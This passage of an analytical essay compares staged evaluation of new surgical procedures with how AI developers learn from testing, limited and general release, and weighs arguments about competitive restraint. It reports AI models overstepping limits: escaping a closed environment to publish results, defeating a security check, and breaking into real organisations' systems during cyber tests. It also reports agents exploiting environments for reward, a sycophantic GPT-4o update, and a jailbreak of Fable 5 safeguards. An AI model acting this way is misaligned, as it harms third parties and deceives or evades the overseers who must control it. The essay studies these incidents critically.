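McCulloch, who helped create IDEAL, and colleagues checked whether surgical research had improved since IDEAL was published in 2009. They compared samples of 25 papers from 2000–04 with similar samples from 2010–14. The share of randomised trials that tried to address bias from surgeons' learning curves rose from 20 to 44 percent. The share that built on data surgeons had already collected jointly rose from 20 to 36 percent. With such small samples, either change could be due to chance.

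Other habits did not improve. Only 16 percent of the early development studies in either period explained how surgeons had changed the operation, which is the main purpose of stage 2a. None of the sampled trials mentioned IDEAL, and McCulloch and colleagues concluded that it had probably "contributed only slightly" to the improvements. They blamed career incentives, among other things, because a surgeon can quickly and cheaply publish a series of cases from old records, and journals will accept it.

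Interest in the IDEAL framework was growing by the time of its 2019 revision. Hirst and colleagues counted 552 papers citing its main publications by October 2017, and agencies in Canada and the Netherlands were using it to assess new technologies. But researchers complained that the original recommendations were too general to follow. To revise them, Hirst and colleagues surveyed 56 surgeons, statisticians, ethicists and other experts, then settled the remaining disagreements at a meeting in Oxford.

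The new version did not remove the confusion. Jane Blazeby, who co-wrote it, led a team that reviewed 48 papers whose authors said they had followed IDEAL. NIHR Bristol Biomedical Research Centre's *Study highlights challenges in reporting surgical innovation* summarises the 2024 findings of Richards, Blazeby and their colleagues. Authors used words such as "new", "novel" and "first-in-human" without defining them, and some papers described the same procedure as new, modified and established.

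The authors also gave different reasons for choosing a stage. In 36 of the papers they cited gaps in the published evidence, and in 32 they said the procedure's feasibility or safety was unknown. Both are true of almost any new operation, so they do little to distinguish one stage from another. This matters because a surgical team that can decide for itself that its operation has reached stage 2b can bring in more hospitals and patients before the technique has settled.

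There is little evidence that patients do better when surgeons follow IDEAL. Hirst and colleagues wrote that experience of using it in a planned way was limited, and called for research on its effects. Such research would be difficult because surgeons who volunteer to follow a demanding framework are probably more careful in other ways. The case for IDEAL rests mostly on its logic and on the harm done by operations that spread without similar evaluation.

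Norway's experience suggests that good advice alone does not keep new operations within clinical trials. In 2017, more than a year before the halt, national guidelines said that taTME was still under development and that hospitals should use it only in clinical trials. Hospitals were free to ignore this advice, and Ukom found that only one of the seven hospitals said it had introduced the method as part of a trial.

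The Dutch surgeons did more of what IDEAL recommends. They trained hospitals in a planned way, recorded each hospital's first patients and had outsiders audit the results. Early patients were still harmed, but the records and audits showed where the harm was concentrated and suggested a cause. Surgeons in an international trial of taTME now have to add a second stitch to keep the rectum closed and then wash out the area.

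### Approving robots while evidence is gathered

Health authorities can also allow the use of a technology on condition that someone studies it. In April 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues treatment guidance in England, conditionally recommended 11 surgical robots, five for soft-tissue operations such as removing tumours and six for orthopaedic operations such as replacing knees. National Health Service hospitals could use them for three years while more evidence was collected, and NICE would then review its decision.

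Under IDEAL, researchers try to finish the main comparison before an operation becomes common, whereas NICE allowed fairly wide use while the evidence was still incomplete. NICE's approach makes more sense for a technology that hospitals already use, since a ban would stop experienced surgeons as well as beginners. It also lets researchers observe robots in ordinary hospitals, where surgeons are less practised than in the best centres.

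But using a new operation produces good evidence only if hospitals record the right outcomes and compare similar patients. American hospitals used keyhole hysterectomy for years before anyone did both well. Three years would also be too short to measure five-year cancer survival, the most important outcome, so a robot could pass its review on operating times and hospital stays alone.

A conditional approval also has to be reversible in practice. By the time of the review, hospitals will have spent heavily on robots and trained their surgeons to use them, and some surgeons may have lost practice at the older operations. NICE could still withdraw its recommendation, but that would be much harder than withholding it at the start.

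## What AI developers have learned at each stage of release

AI developers have no agreed equivalent of IDEAL's stages, but they have published enough accounts of their own failures that we can see who was using a system when someone noticed a problem. Premise 4 would look strong if most safety lessons came from general release, but it looks weak wherever the developer could have learned the same thing from a few hundred users or a better test.

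### GPT-3's first customers

The unexpected misuse of GPT-3 is probably the best example of something developers could learn only from real use. OpenAI learned about it while access was still limited by a waiting list, and opened GPT-3 to general use only after this experience had made it more confident that it could detect misuse.

Some of the other lessons didn't require customers. OpenAI had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research model, so it had filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. It was also slow to act against some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. A careful review before launch could have caught the lighter filtering and perhaps the lack of a clear policy.

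Real use also left large questions open. OpenAI saw that its models made copywriters much more productive, which sometimes created jobs and sometimes displaced them, but it did not know the net effect. Its internal attempts to measure social impact often raised more questions than they answered. Gans argued that only wide use can reveal how people adapt to AI. OpenAI's experience suggests that wide use isn't enough, because somebody also has to measure the effects, and a developer sees only what happens inside its own service.

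### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

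The cause was in training, which uses reward signals to make a model favor some answers over others. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before launch. OpenAI then tried it on a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those who had the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm their suspicion. It launched the update based on the users' response.

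A small release can mislead developers. OpenAI started with one in this case and drew the wrong conclusion, because it was measuring whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. A bigger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. Surgeons made a similar mistake when they judged taTME by the tissue they removed.

A small trial with the right measure would probably have been enough to detect the problem. If, for example, the old version flattered users in 10 percent of conversations and the update did so in 20 percent, scoring about 200 conversations with each version would have given an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI also knew to look for sycophancy, because its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it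 was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

OpenAI did learn from general release how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A handful of testers could not have shown this, but the company could have learned it by studying how people used the existing version, without giving them a worse one.

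Nobody knows how much harm the update did. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If the update had led one user in a million to make a serious mistake, up to 500 people would have been affected. OpenAI reduced the problem late on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, then fully withdrew the update over about 24 hours starting on Monday. That was fast, but it would have come too late for anyone who had already quit a job or stopped a treatment on the model's advice.

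Four days after it began the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over bad behaviour even when users' ratings were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It was then too early to know whether later models would flatter people less.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

A year later, OpenAI found a more dangerous kind of failure before any customer had the model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes a model that could work alone on one problem for a very long time and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited group of staff and monitored what it did.

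Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user, but this model often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it got out of its closed environment and posted research results on a public website, although it had instructions to report them only inside the company. In another, it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together defeated a security check. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior because they were mostly suited to models that worked for shorter periods.

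OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue.

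To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, though safeguards ought to do well on the failures that prompted them. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its original actions in the replays. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

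OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience supports premise 1, because use by staff exposed behaviour that the tests had missed. But the public never had the model, so the case is not evidence that developers need general release. It was closer to a staged release that went wrong at an early step, and the developer then repaired the model.

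Even the contrast between deployment and testing is less sharp than OpenAI suggests. One of the two main examples of what deployment teaches, the model posting its results publicly, happened during an internal evaluation. Longer tests might have revealed the behaviour earlier, and OpenAI itself says that tests should match the length of the tasks people will give a model.

The direct harm was slight but irreversible. The results belonged to a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The model leaked a useful training method this time, but if it had published something dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

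The lesson also failed to prevent a worse incident, the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed the day after it published this account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigators found a possible contributing cause in one training run. During that run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and some received rewards for results they obtained this way. OpenAI's own records contained evidence of the danger, but such evidence can prevent harm only if someone acts on it.

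### Mythos for selected defenders

The clearest recent example of a limited release is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. It was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and the company said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic explained in the model's system card, a published report on its abilities and safety tests, that it made this decision because the model was far more capable than its predecessor.

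The main worry about Mythos was hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company used the model to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for strong security, for 27 years. Mythos's ability to find such flaws was the most important fact about it, and Anthropic discovered this by testing the model, without needing the public to use it.

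Project Glasswing gave the model to defenders first. Eleven launch partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical systems could use it to find and fix flaws in their software.

By June 2, these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, or about 200 each. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the slow part was now checking each flaw, reporting it to the software's maintainers, and getting a repair to users, rather than finding the flaw. Anthropic could hardly have measured this in a laboratory, because it depended on how quickly other organisations could work, but about 50 organisations were enough to reveal it. In response, the company invited about 150 more and shifted its help toward repairs.

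A limited release of this kind protects many people without access, because they use the software that the partners repair. But it leaves out most defenders. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, and expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Meanwhile, Anthropic tried out new safeguards on a less dangerous model than Mythos, so an attacker who got past them would have a weaker tool. About a week after announcing Project Glasswing, it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with programs that detect and block risky requests about hacking. It had also experimented with reducing the model's hacking ability during training.

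Testing safeguards on Opus 4.7 before releasing a stronger model is a sensible form of iterative deployment, because Anthropic could learn from public use of the weaker model first. How much it learned depends on how well the results apply to the stronger model. Programmers probably ask both models much the same harmless questions, so the trial should show fairly well how often the safeguards block legitimate work. The trial is less informative about determined criminals, who have less reason to spend weeks trying to get past the safeguards on a weaker model. When Anthropic later explained the improved safeguards, it credited a few months of work without separating out what it had learned from users of Opus 4.7.

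### Fable for everyone

On June 9, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and went only to selected defenders. Fable 5 went on general release, but the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests about hacking, most biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities.

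A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for such a release. It now called its own safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The work may have been nearly complete on June 2, but outsiders relying on the company's statements could not have known what changed that week. The decision would have been easier to judge if Anthropic had published a standard in advance.

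Anthropic had test results to support the release. In more than 1,000 hours, outside researchers competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress toward one in a brief trial. Much of the preparation was laboratory work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

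The company expected to keep learning after launch, mainly about false alarms. It had set the safeguards at a level that would block many harmless requests, and said they intervened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that these interruptions should become rarer as testing continued. Wide use helps developers find false alarms because ordinary users make harmless requests that testers would not think of. But fixing false alarms improves the model's usefulness much more than its safety.

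Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Three days after launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both Fable and Mythos for everyone that evening.

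Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the comparison is sensible and others can repeat it.

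Anthropic trained a new safeguard that it says stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the safeguard also interrupts more harmless programming work. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after losing it. The withdrawal was an unplanned test of premise 3. Anthropic could withdraw a closed model within hours, but only by cutting off customers who had done nothing wrong and may have come to depend on it.

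Anthropic may not have needed a general release to find the bypass. Amazon's cloud business was already a Glasswing partner, so Anthropic could have asked Amazon's researchers to attack the safeguards for a few weeks before everyone else got the model. The suspension also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic could have noticed that problem without releasing the model at all.

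Anthropic then began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. A bypass that reveals only what weaker models already reveal would score low on the first criterion. If everyone had accepted the scale in May, the argument in June would have been about what score to assign.

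The company kept at least the general arrangement for later models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes another pair of models with a shared core, one for the public and one for vetted organisations. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. AWS (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 comes with additional rules on safety review and data retention, which help a developer spot attacks spread over many requests. Developers can easily reuse the arrangement for each new generation of models, but the safeguards may not carry over as easily, because attackers have more to gain by defeating them as models become stronger.

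### Tests that reached real organisations

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during these tests. In August, the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

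In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other. The models also ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, because the tests were meant to measure everything they could do.

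When the models couldn't solve the exercise as intended, they looked outside it. One reached a real company's database, which contained several hundred rows. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour it was available. Anthropic managed to contact two of the first three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

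Such failures are hard to find with spot checks. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six.

Anthropic's first explanation of the cybersecurity incidents was too favorable to its models. In July, it called the incidents mostly an operational failure and said that Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew this explanation and admitted that it should not have relied on the models' statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs.

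Anthropic had by then rerun the models from various points in the original records, changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, kept attacking even when it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model had seemed more responsible because it originally stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

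A developer can therefore draw the wrong lesson from experience. If Anthropic had stopped investigating in July, it would have fixed its internet settings but learned much less about its models.

The pre-release tests meant to reveal such behaviour had not done so. Anthropic reported when it launched Mythos 5 in June that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. By September, it said that Mythos 5 appeared to do unusually badly on tests of the behaviours involved. Until then, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

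Once the company knew what to look for, it could build such an exercise safely. In a sealed replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The company could therefore have learned this without the break-ins, although nobody thought of the test until real ones had happened. The lower rate may reflect progress, but a replica can't confirm that, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

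The incidents also make it harder to call a model "less dangerous". Opus 4.7, on which Anthropic had tried its safeguards, caused what it called in July the most serious impact. The model identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway, on the assumption that the company was part of the exercise. Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, but developers routinely remove such protections for testing, which can make an unreleased model more dangerous than the version customers get.

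Properly isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four break-ins, but testers sometimes allow access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. More realistic tests are more informative but put more outsiders at risk, so critics who want longer testing before release should also want strict rules about where it happens.

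### Which lessons developers publish

Nearly everything we know about these cases comes from the companies involved, which choose what to publish. OpenAI said in 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. Such figures would let outsiders compare what developers learn at each stage, but most published accounts describe individual incidents. Only Anthropic's account of its tests gives both the number of failures and the number of runs it searched.

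Selective disclosure probably makes general release look more instructive than it is. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT was flattering users, so OpenAI had little choice but to explain. The public learns of a failure inside a company only if the company publishes it or an outsider notices, so some lessons from testing and internal use must be missing from the public record. Companies also have a reason to prefer stories in which they caught the problem in time, and OpenAI ends its account of its long-running model by endorsing the policy it already had.

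Publication helps other developers when it happens. Anthropic began searching its records because OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face breach, and then urged other laboratories to search theirs. KC and colleagues looked for this kind of learning from colleagues' failures among heart surgeons, and here it happened between organisations. But admitting a failure carries legal risk. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach. For a similar reason, Hirst and colleagues wanted to protect surgeons who report failed first operations.

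Independent investigators could make the published record more reliable. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its records and staff for a study of the four incidents. The company also plans to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, under set criteria for what to report and when.

The table arranges the cases by the narrowest stage at which the main lesson appeared.

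| Stage | Case | Main lesson | Would narrower use or better tests have shown it? | Known harm | Effect on later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Claude cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Models discounted signs that targets were real | Probably; a sealed replica later produced similar behaviour | Break-ins at outside organisations | New tests; lower rates of harmful action in newer models, in simulation |
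| Internal use | OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | A persistent model works around restrictions | Perhaps, with longer tests | Unauthorised publication of research results | New tests, training and monitoring before access resumed |
| Limited release | GPT-3, 2020–22 | Misuse differed from what staff had feared | Laboratory tests probably not; limited access was enough | Spam and abusive content, with no published count | Filters that also cleaned later training data |
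| Limited release | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them | Laboratory tests probably not; about 50 organisations were enough | A backlog of flaws awaiting repair | More partners and more help with repairs |
| General release | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Users' approval can reward flattery | Yes, with a small trial that measured flattery | Bad advice to an unknown number of users | Promised sycophancy tests and stricter launch rules |
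| General release | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Safeguards had a narrow gap, and nobody had agreed how to rate it | Probably, if partners had attacked the safeguards first | No harmful result known to Anthropic by June 12; 19 days without access | A new safeguard and a draft severity scale |

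## Would restraint hand the experience to less careful developers?

Most of the lessons in these cases came, or could have come, from testing or narrow use. A developer might accept this and still refuse to wait because it fears that a less careful company would take its place. But a company can hold back a model and lose sales while its staff go on learning, so experience is not a single thing that a company either has or gives up, as Premise 5 assumes.

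### What a developer loses by holding back

| Kind of experience | Lost by delaying release | Lost by releasing narrowly | Lost by stopping development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skill | Almost nothing, if staff keep building and using models | Almost nothing | A great deal, as methods move on and people leave |
| Data from use | A few months of data about the new model | Most of the volume, but few of the early safety lessons | All data about models it would have built |
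| Revenue and computing power | The extra sales the new model would have brought | Sales to customers without access | More each month, as existing models age |
| Influence on norms and law | Little | Little | Uncertain, because a pause may persuade people at first but weaken the company later |

Staff can learn a lot from a model that the public never sees, and can use it to help build the next one. If AI is speeding up this work, as Amodei believes, a developer that stops for a few months now falls further behind its rivals than it would have before. A rival that gets three months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, but twice as capable if it doubles every three.

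Data from use matters more for products. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could gain a technical edge by training those models directly on users' feedback. A company with few users would miss out on that edge. But the edge is mostly commercial, and the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter its users showed that training on users' approval can also make a model worse.

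The financial loss depends heavily on how long the restraint lasts. Suppose a company sells $3 billion of AI services a month, and a new model would add 20 percent. Delaying the model by two months costs $1.2 billion, or about 3 percent of a year's sales. If the company stops development and loses 5 percent of its remaining sales each month, its monthly sales will be down by nearly half after a year. Customers can also switch to competitors. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and scored almost as well.

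Influence on other developers seems to depend least on release. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first in 2023. Anthropic influenced them by publishing a policy, which it could have done without selling its newest model. A company with no frontier models would probably find it harder to get rivals to copy its policies, but a company can delay release and still develop frontier models.

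### How far behind the followers are

A developer with a long lead can wait without falling behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lead of closed models over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well on a common index, and counted the days between the two.

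On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and grew because no better open-weight model followed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be longer.

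Other measurements differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune their models to public tests, even unintentionally, so the private tests may be a better guide to general ability.

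The gap also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that is right, a leading developer has a longer lead in one of the most dangerous abilities than the general scores suggest. But a follower can do harm without catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 built working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users.

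If open-weight developers kept their pace, Anthropic's six-week training delay would use up nearly half of a 93-day lead over them, and a one-year pause would last almost four times as long as that lead. Other closed developers are closer. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, according to Willison. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53.

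If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or Google might well take the lead before any open-weight developer did. Anthropic has said, in a statement quoted in a commentary on Amodei's September essay, that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation it wants. That change would be a safety problem only if the new front-runner were less careful, and both OpenAI and Google have safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's.

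### Anthropic after Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 is the nearest thing to a test of how much a developer loses through restraint. The company did not obviously fall behind its competitors. In September, Karpf described it as outcompeting OpenAI and noted that it had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. On December 3, Raschka found that its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model.

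Rivals took some months to catch up with the withheld model. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, lists GPT-6 Astra among OpenAI's September releases. Astra scored as well as Claude Fable 5.1, a successor to the first public model in the same class as Mythos Preview. OpenAI had therefore probably matched Mythos Preview within about five months, slightly sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had expected. By the same reasoning, an open-weight model had matched it by November 4, about seven months after the announcement. These are general scores, so a rival could match them and still be worse at hacking.

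One case can't show that restraint is cheap, and several other things could explain why Anthropic did well:

- It withheld this class of model from the public for only nine weeks.
- Its staff had the model throughout, and so did dozens of partner organisations.
- It could keep selling its other models.
- Calling a model too capable to release is good advertising for whatever the company releases next.

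Companies may also withhold models because they are already comfortably ahead, in which case we would expect them to be doing well even if withholding the models didn't help. Nobody knows how much larger Anthropic's lead would have been if it had released Mythos Preview in April.

In a second case, Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra the next month. That release is weak evidence of how far the pause set OpenAI back, because a company can release models it has already trained. The setback would appear later, when the model it did not train would have been ready.

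Both cases suggest that a strong developer can survive weeks of restraint. Anthropic's argument about falling behind is mainly about long halts, and neither case involved one.

### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

Premise 5 became a subject of public argument when Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026. The old policy implied that the company would pause if it could not make its models safe enough, whatever its rivals did, although Williams and Freund explain on GovAI's blog that a footnote let it relax its strict protections if competitors were not taking similar measures. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but the new policy starts from weaker future commitments and strengthens them if rivals do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

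Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended the change mainly by arguing that a lone pause would probably fail as a warning. A company may be unable to show that a model's risks are low or to convince anyone that they are high. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in this position would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

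He also thought the old promise had distorted Anthropic's judgment. If declaring a model dangerous would force the company to stop, its staff would be under great pressure to conclude that the model was not dangerous. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. Williams and Freund accept this point. They would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it was not going to honor.

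Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Many people had taken the commitment to pause as binding, and some complained that Anthropic had let them believe it. Karnofsky accepts that the company bears responsibility for that impression. The complaint also weakens the argument for trusting Anthropic with the lead, because if a company's promises lapse when competition becomes intense, outsiders have less reason to prefer it to its competitors at that point.

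Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal. A company that admits to high risk in a published report and then deploys anyway will probably cause less alarm. They also fear that other developers will weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic as an excuse. They were less troubled than some critics, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

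In their most important objection, the critics agreed with Anthropic that the collective action problem is real, but argued that the remedy is therefore a rule that binds everyone. They thought Anthropic was doing less to get such a rule than its own reasoning required. Karnofsky answered that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Amodei has since outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of development, which is much closer to what the critics asked for.

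Karnofsky did not believe that a policy like the old one would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. Within six months, OpenAI had paused its frontier training, and in November Anthropic delayed its next training run. He may still be right about written promises, because OpenAI was reacting to an accident and Anthropic's policy no longer required a delay. But the two decisions make it harder to argue that competition always prevents a company from slowing down alone.

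### Which developer is the careful one?

Every developer can tell itself that it is the careful one. If five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong, but by premise 5, all five should keep going. A company also gives up nothing by holding this belief, since it justifies what the company's investors want anyway.

Outsiders have reason to doubt any simple ranking of developers by how careful they are. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into four organisations during tests. But Moonshot, a Chinese company trailing the leaders, showed some restraint. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights.

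Defenders of premise 5 can reply that developers still differ in ways that matter. Moonshot's precaution is weaker than it looks, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing skill back in. Amodei's concern about authoritarian states doesn't depend on how careful developers are, since a government could build a very reliable system and use it to oppress people.

These replies are reasonable, but they require evidence about the particular rival that would gain from a delay. It isn't enough for that rival to be slightly worse. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, and three more months of testing would halve it. Waiting gives a rival a 30 percent chance of releasing first, and for simplicity only the first release matters. If the rival's release carries a 2 percent risk, the total risk of waiting is

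0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.95%,

which is slightly lower than the risk of releasing now. Waiting becomes the worse choice only if the rival's release carries a risk above about 2.2 percent. The rival therefore has to be more than twice as dangerous as the developer would be if it released immediately.

Outside evaluators could help to establish which developers are less careful. Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators could check whether each company does what it promises. Until a developer's rivals also admit evaluators, its belief that those rivals are less careful is mostly a guess.

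### What a release teaches rivals

Premise 5 assumes that a developer keeps the experience it gains from a release, but some of it goes to competitors. They can study the product, learn what customers pay for and use its success to raise money, as Mowshowitz thinks they did after ChatGPT. They can also distil the model, which means training a weaker model on its answers, but only if people outside the developer can use it.

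People disagree about how much followers rely on distillation. 佘 recounts that American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all took action against it in 2026. After Anthropic strengthened its defences, Chinese developers released no major models for about two months, which some people took as an admission that they had depended on distillation. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. 佘 calls the model a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese progress is all copying, and argues that distillation can help a company catch up but not take the lead. Moonshot credits its previous model's gains to its own technical inventions.

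The new model is good evidence that followers can progress without easy access to their rivals' answers. Copying may still have played a part, since Moonshot could have used answers collected before the defences improved. If followers got half of their progress from studying public models, a leader that withheld its new models would extend a 93-day lead to about 186 days, so restraint would protect the lead better than release.

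Developers can answer that rivals will discover most things for themselves, and that withholding a model doesn't stop it from spurring them on. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, every competitor learned that such a model was possible, even though few of them could use it. But knowing that a model is possible is less useful than having millions of its answers. A developer worried about careless rivals should count what they would learn from the model as a reason against release.

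### Limits that every developer would keep

A developer that slows down at the same time as its rivals keeps its position relative to them, so joint restraint would greatly weaken premise 5 if enough developers took part and could check on one another. In February, Karnofsky doubted that current competitors would slow down together, because he thought some companies close to the frontier would see another's pause as an opportunity. By September, the leaders of at least three companies were more receptive. Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow down.

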